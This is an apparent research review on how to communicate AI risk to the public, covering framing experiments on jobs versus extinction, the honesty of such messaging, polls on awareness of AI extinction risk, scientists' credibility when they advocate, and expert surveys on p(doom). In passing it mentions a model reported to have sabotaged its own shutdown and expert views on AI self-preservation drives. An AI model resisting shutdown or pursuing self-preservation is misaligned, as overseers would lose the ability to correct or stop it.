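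Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment in which each person considered one candidate with one position on AI. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. People aren't very good at predicting their own votes, but random assignment still makes the comparison between positions fair.

Distrust of companies is popular up to a point. In the same survey, 44% agreed with an unattributed quotation in which Senator Josh Hawley accused AI of installing "a rich and powerful elite", while 60% agreed with a gentler one in which Pope Leo XIV asked AI's builders to use moral judgement. Seismic's inequality messages did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34. Attacking rich executives may also make AI a partisan issue, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) that politicising AI makes people harder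 to mobilise.

Job loss has the strongest case as a framing that gets attention, but it can lead people to support policies the speaker didn't intend. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that among some groups of workers, those who thought AI would replace them were more likely to support redistributing income. The correlation is weak, but it makes sense, because people who fear losing their salary will naturally ask for money. Taxing AI companies to provide that money wouldn't make the companies' models any easier to control.

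### Is it honest to lead with jobs?

Someone whose main fear is extinction can talk about jobs without saying anything false, and most people who want to persuade somebody start with what that person already cares about. But listeners also infer the speaker's motives and what would satisfy the speaker, so MIRI's warning that supporters will feel tricked applies well here.

Seismic answers that the same rules serve both purposes. Safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers could all follow from a scandal about chatbots and teenagers, and would still be in force when a more dangerous system arrived. Where the rules overlap, campaigners don't have to mislead anyone, because a parent who supports audits because of chatbots gets the audits. Trippenbach and colleagues admit, however, that such a campaign could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

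The overlap is smallest for the most drastic policy, a halt to AI development. One critic of building a coalition around jobs pointed out that halting now would cause a recession, which would split people worried about unemployment from people worried about extinction. A campaigner who wants a halt therefore has much more to disclose than one who wants audits.

A framing milder than extinction can also be false. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI, and its report included a test of a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate "75 percent of our jobs" within five years. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the figure has no credible basis in economic research. If a speaker rejects exaggeration about extinction but repeats a number like that, the jobs message is less honest than the extinction message.

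Leading with jobs is honest if the claims about jobs are true, the speaker cares about jobs, and the speaker mentions the larger worry before asking for support. Hiding that worry would be dishonest, and foolish on social media, because a voter who sees the video about jobs can find the speaker's p(doom) in a few seconds.

A test from the summer of 2026 suggests that speakers may not have to choose between present concerns and catastrophic risks. The research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covering AI systems that have already misbehaved, then catastrophe, and ending with specific rules. The stated plan was to win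 credibility on present concerns and "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". The same script does tell the audience about those risks, though the plan sounds calculating.

### Do the older results still hold?

Engagious ran its first round in late July. The script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe believable. The warnings convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives. Both groups supported the proposed rules, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. After the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack for the second round, in August. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack. Many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

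People weren't assigned to the two rounds at random, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, including a new line that admitted how much all this sounded like Hollywood. The attack therefore can't explain the whole difference. But the result is what Seismic's own theory would predict. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that the 1983 television film *The Day After* alarmed Americans about nuclear war, another existential threat, because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If a real example makes a threat more alarming, the lack of one may partly explain why extinction came last in October 2025.

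Public awareness of AI extinction risk was also rising. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough, but with about 300 people per survey, the last rise is larger than chance would easily produce.

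Coxon's thread then reached a very large audience in September 2026, so a control group recruited today would include many people who had already heard the message, as Hoes and Gilardi's control group probably did. That alone would shrink the measured effect of another warning, even if it were as persuasive as before. The Harvard results are consistent with this, since the people who knew most about the arguments changed their views least.

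The ranking of the themes is the finding most likely to have changed, and checking it would be quick, since Seismic's fieldwork took two days. Repeating the study with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk still comes last, and adding a control group and a real petition would show whether any of the messages gets people to act.

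## Does speaking out cost researchers credibility?

A message can persuade people and still make them trust the speaker less. Framing experiments rarely measure this effect. Most of the evidence comes from climate science, where researchers have worried about it for longer.

### Advocacy, party politics and arrests

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University had more than 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes six versions of the post, ranging from a plain finding about carbon dioxide levels to a call for a specific policy.

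One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* that readers found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described new evidence. This held when he called for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear plants, which suggests that readers objected to that policy rather than to his recommending one. The team's 2017 paper concluded that climate scientists had "considerable latitude" to advocate, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

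The test was fairly mild, since participants saw only one post and not the interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. Conservatives trusted Wilson less whatever he wrote, so an advocate who is unpopular with conservatives can't assume the advocacy is the reason.

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, tested how openly political posts affect scientists' credibility. They built fictional academic profiles from real tweets about issues such as abortion and immigration, and had 1,700 Americans rate them. Respondents found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and stronger posts reduced credibility more. A second sample of 2,000 gave the same main results.

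These averages combine Democrats and Republicans, who reacted differently. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about the same but lost trust in Republican-leaning ones, while Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican ones. If a scientist's posts make no difference to half of an audience, an average loss of 11% means a loss of about 22% among the other half.

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, February 2026) reported two experiments on protest. In the first, 491 Americans compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures and interviews. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist arrested for blocking a railway with one who only taught and did research.

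| What the scientist did | Compared with | Loss of credibility | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for lower emissions from coal plants | Describing new evidence | None noticeable | Kotcher and colleagues |
| Called for more nuclear plants | Describing new evidence | Slight | Kotcher and colleagues |
| Posted moderate political views | Neutral posts | 7% (Democrat), 9% (Republican) | Alabrese and colleagues |
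| Posted strong political views | Neutral posts | 11% (Democrat), 39% (Republican) | Alabrese and colleagues |
| Attended rallies | Lectures and interviews | 0.15 standard deviations (competence) | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Blocked a railway | Teaching and research | 0.54 standard deviations (trust in findings) | Thürmer and colleagues |

Most of the disagreement between these studies probably arises because recommending a policy, signalling a party and reporting a danger are different acts. A recommendation reveals what the scientist wants, and how much credibility the scientist loses seems to depend on how people feel about the policy. A partisan post also reveals which side the scientist takes in many other arguments. A technical warning, such as a report that a model sabotaged its own shutdown, is most like Wilson's post about carbon dioxide, the baseline in Kotcher's experiment.

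By this reasoning, Miles's explanations of alignment papers should do very little harm to his credibility with the public. A call for a pause is policy advocacy, and its effect on credibility would depend on how popular a pause is. An attack on a party's donors would be riskier than either. But audiences can treat shared research as political too. In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues found that Republicans gave less credibility to economists who only shared research that conflicted with Republican views.

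In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) found no sign that a scientist who joined a protest lost credibility compared with one who only endorsed it. As Thürmer and colleagues point out, both scientists had sided with the protesters, so the experiment couldn't show whether taking a side reduces credibility.

Most people don't object in general to scientists advocating for policies. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They found that 83% wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science, and only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter had no opinion on scientists' involvement in policy. This result doesn't contradict the experiments, because someone can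 approve of advocacy in general and still dislike a particular advocate. The survey defined scientists as people who study subjects such as medicine, physics and history, and few participants would have been thinking of AI developers.

Scientists seem to overestimate how much credibility they lose by speaking out. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, and their guesses were too high. Many said they hesitated to share political views online.

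### Admitting uncertainty and giving a number

AI safety researchers often state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and they may fear that a number sounds either made up or evasive. The closest evidence is about less alarming subjects. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw only a figure, on a subject such as migration, and others also learned how uncertain it was. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the text described it in words instead of giving a numerical range.

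In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons studied how people judge advice about uncertain events. Across 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability.

This suggests that Hubinger lost little credibility by putting the chance of human extinction above 10%, and that he would have lost more by just saying he didn't know. But neither set of experiments tested a number like his. A migration figure has a margin of error that statisticians can calculate, while a p(doom) is a personal judgement. People can also soon check an adviser's forecasts of everyday events against what happened, which they can't do with forecasts of human extinction.

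Scientists may lose more credibility by being open about their values than by being open about uncertainty. The two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values can lose credibility. The effect seemed to depend on whether the reader shared those values and whether the scientist was recommending a policy or only describing the evidence. Scientists may have a duty to be open about their values anyway, according to the paper.

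### How far people trust AI scientists

AI scientists start with a worse reputation among Americans than climate scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), a study connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists came last overall, mainly because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports that AI scientists averaged 2.26 out of 5 on that question in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, while climate scientists averaged 2.99.

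People who warn about AI are confirming something that much of the public already suspects, which ought to help them. But the survey questions covered AI scientists as one group, so the results can't show whether people distinguish between those who build the systems and those who study the dangers. Many researchers, including Hubinger, work at companies that do both.

The speaker's employer probably matters. In a survey of 4,262 British adults reported in Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 63% rated their overall trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher, but only 34% had high trust in scientists at private companies. In a Pew survey covered by The Next Web (2026), 59% of Americans distrusted companies on AI, though 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, and the trusted sources included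 AI researchers at universities and nonprofits. One in five trusted nobody, a result that the institute, which campaigns on the issue, had no obvious reason to want.

Perceived motives also affect credibility. The British researchers concluded that trust depends less on how expert people think scientists are than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". *There is not one public* cites earlier research in which people were more willing to let scientists influence policy if they thought the scientists cared about the public interest. Coxon's resignation made his motives easier to judge than those of someone still working at a laboratory, though no survey has measured how much that helped him.

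The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and found that AI had not become a party issue, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A researcher who avoids party politics may therefore still meet a partisan reaction simply for being a scientist. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, although fewer do than before the pandemic.

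### What other AI researchers think

Researchers need credibility with their peers as well as with the public. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that only a scientist's peers can judge whether the work is objective.

The public and AI experts also differ in how risky they think AI is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated short scenarios about AI's future. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. Someone who warns about AI is therefore telling the public roughly what it already thinks, while telling many colleagues that they worry too little.

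In January 2024, AI Impacts published the largest survey of AI researchers' views on extinction, with answers from 2,778 of them. Half put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

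His most specific complaint was that, for some questions, researchers had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of anyone building such a machine, and a 10% chance that it would then cause extinction. The researcher's overall estimate is 2%, but a careless journalist could report it as 10%. The complaint is fair for those questions, but it applies less to the one behind the 5% headlines, which asked about "future AI advances" in general.

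There is better support for Dietterich's broader worry that wording shapes the answers. AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for extinction from AI advances of any kind, but 10% for extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so the answers are rough guesses. This suggests Dietterich was right that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis.

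Refusals like his also make survey results harder to interpret. AI Impacts approached about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% replied. The true share who would answer 5% or more could be anywhere from about 7%, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 5%, to about 93%, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show where the true share falls between them.

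Katja Grace, who co-led the survey and wrote the essay on slowing down AI, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is reasonable, and the answers show that the worry extends beyond a few eccentrics, but they can't establish how large the risk is.

Critics also objected to AI Impacts' funding from supporters of effective altruism. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because he thought it encouraged "baseless speculation" and drew attention away from urgent problems. The field's reputation harmed its research here, because sceptics, whose answers matter most, will be less likely to respond to a survey they consider partisan.

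### Do they reject the arguments, the tone or a second-hand version?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. The table shows how many agreed with some of his statements.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
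| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Few of these experts thought the subject was silly. The sceptics mostly rejected particular premises, especially that AGI might arrive soon or come from existing methods. Field published these answers in February 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since, so the figures on timing may be well out of date.

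Field favours another explanation, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. He found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Miles's tea-making robot, or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

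It's hard to tell whether knowing about AI safety ideas makes people worry or whether people who already worry read more about them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a fellowship that funded the study. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People can also know the idea without knowing its name, since half of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge although most barely knew the term.

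The short passages that Field gave participants changed fewer minds than we would expect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle to agreement. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the hope that colleagues would agree if the arguments were properly explained to them.

There are some signs that tone matters. Of the four passages, participants responded most favourably to the one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who co-wrote a standard textbook, but the differences between passages were too small to rule out chance. One participant dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained about naive extrapolation from a graph. The second complaint is about evidence rather than style, so a calmer author making the same extrapolation would probably have received it too.

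Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying "AI safety" to existential risk excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, and makes people who doubt the extinction risk resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers and found a lot of work on practical problems, most often on systems that fail when their data is noisy or unusual. If all of this counts as safety work, the field is broader than its reputation. The review didn't measure whether anyone had stayed away because of the association with existential risk.

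The evidence best supports the first explanation, that sceptical researchers reject specific claims about when and how AI will become dangerous. Unfamiliarity probably also contributes to their scepticism. If so, a speaker who wants technical credibility would do better to defend those claims in detail than to soften the delivery.

### Why researchers stay on X

Leaving X would avoid some of these risks, but it might also hurt a researcher's career. *Tweets to Citations* (2024), by Iain Weissburg and colleagues, examined more than 8,000 machine-learning papers shared by the accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who select new papers for a large audience of researchers. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of similar papers they hadn't shared.

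The problem is that AK and Komatsuzaki choose papers they think are good. Weissburg and colleagues matched papers on characteristics such as date, venue and topic, but it is much harder to match them on how exciting the results were. Suppose excellent papers get 60 citations each, ordinary ones get 20, and posts have no effect. If most of the shared papers are excellent and most of the others are ordinary, the shared papers will still have three times the median citations.

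In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Trevor Branch and other life scientists with large Twitter followings avoided this problem by choosing at random which articles to tweet about. They repeatedly took five articles from the same journal and month and tweeted about one. Downloads of the tweeted articles immediately rose to about three times those of the others. After three years, the tweeted articles had 7 to 12% more citations, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect may be larger in AI, which moves faster and relies more on X, but it is probably much smaller than a doubling.

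Posting can bring professional benefits besides citations. Alabrese and colleagues mention research linking Twitter activity to better prospects in the academic job market, and a safety researcher may also find collaborators or funders there. None of these studies separates posts about papers from posts about extinction. Researchers usually make both from the same account, so people who followed them for their papers also see their warnings.

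### Can a few people damage a whole field?

Many researchers worry less about harming their own reputation than about the harm the most extreme person in the field could do. If one well-known figure says something outrageous, the public may distrust everyone who works on AI safety.

Experiments disagree about whether one scientist's public advocacy reduces trust in other scientists. Kotcher's participants thought no worse of the scientific community after reading Wilson's posts. But Thürmer and colleagues found that a scientist's arrest reduced trust in others working on the same topic from 5.52 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale. That drop is a quarter of a standard deviation, about half the size of the drop in trust in the scientist's own findings. Trust did not fall significantly among participants who considered themselves activists. It fell more among those who did little for the environment,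 who are the people a campaign most needs to win over.

The design probably exaggerates the damage. Participants rated the field immediately after reading about the arrest, when they had little other information. In real life they would also hear from other scientists, and the memory of one arrest would fade. But the experiment showed the activist only once, and the public sees a famous person repeatedly, which could increase the damage.

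Social media can also make a minority look like the whole group. In *Politics in academia*, Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer describe linking 296 million tweets to academics' publications. According to Alabrese and colleagues, Garg and Fetzer found that academics with a large reach but less academic impact often skew public perception. Lay readers who learn about AI safety from its most popular accounts may get a similarly distorted impression, though nobody has done the same analysis for this field.

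Surveys so far haven't found the predicted collapse in trust for AI. Two years after Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes in 2023, Americans still counted nonprofit AI researchers among the people they trusted on safety. Most of the experts Field surveyed still thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These surveys can't show how much higher trust would have been without the more extreme statements, and they predate the attack on Altman's home and Coxon's thread.

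A direct test would show each participant one randomly assigned version of an AI researcher's post, such as a plain finding, the same finding with a p(doom) (the researcher's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe), a call for a pause, or an attack on a political party. Participants would then rate the credibility of that researcher and of other AI safety researchers who hadn't posted anything. Asking again some weeks later would show whether any loss of credibility lasts.

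The test would be easy to run on the public, since detecting a 0.1 standard deviation loss of credibility would take about 1,600 people per version. It would be much harder to run on machine-learning researchers, because only about one in ten answers such surveys. Comparing two versions would mean emailing more than 30,000 researchers, about 50% more than AI Impacts contacted. It might be more practical to follow the careers of researchers who speak out and compare their citations, job offers and invitations with those of similar colleagues who stayed quiet. Even then, people who expect to lose a lot by speaking out would mostly stay quiet, so the comparison would make speaking out look safer than it is.
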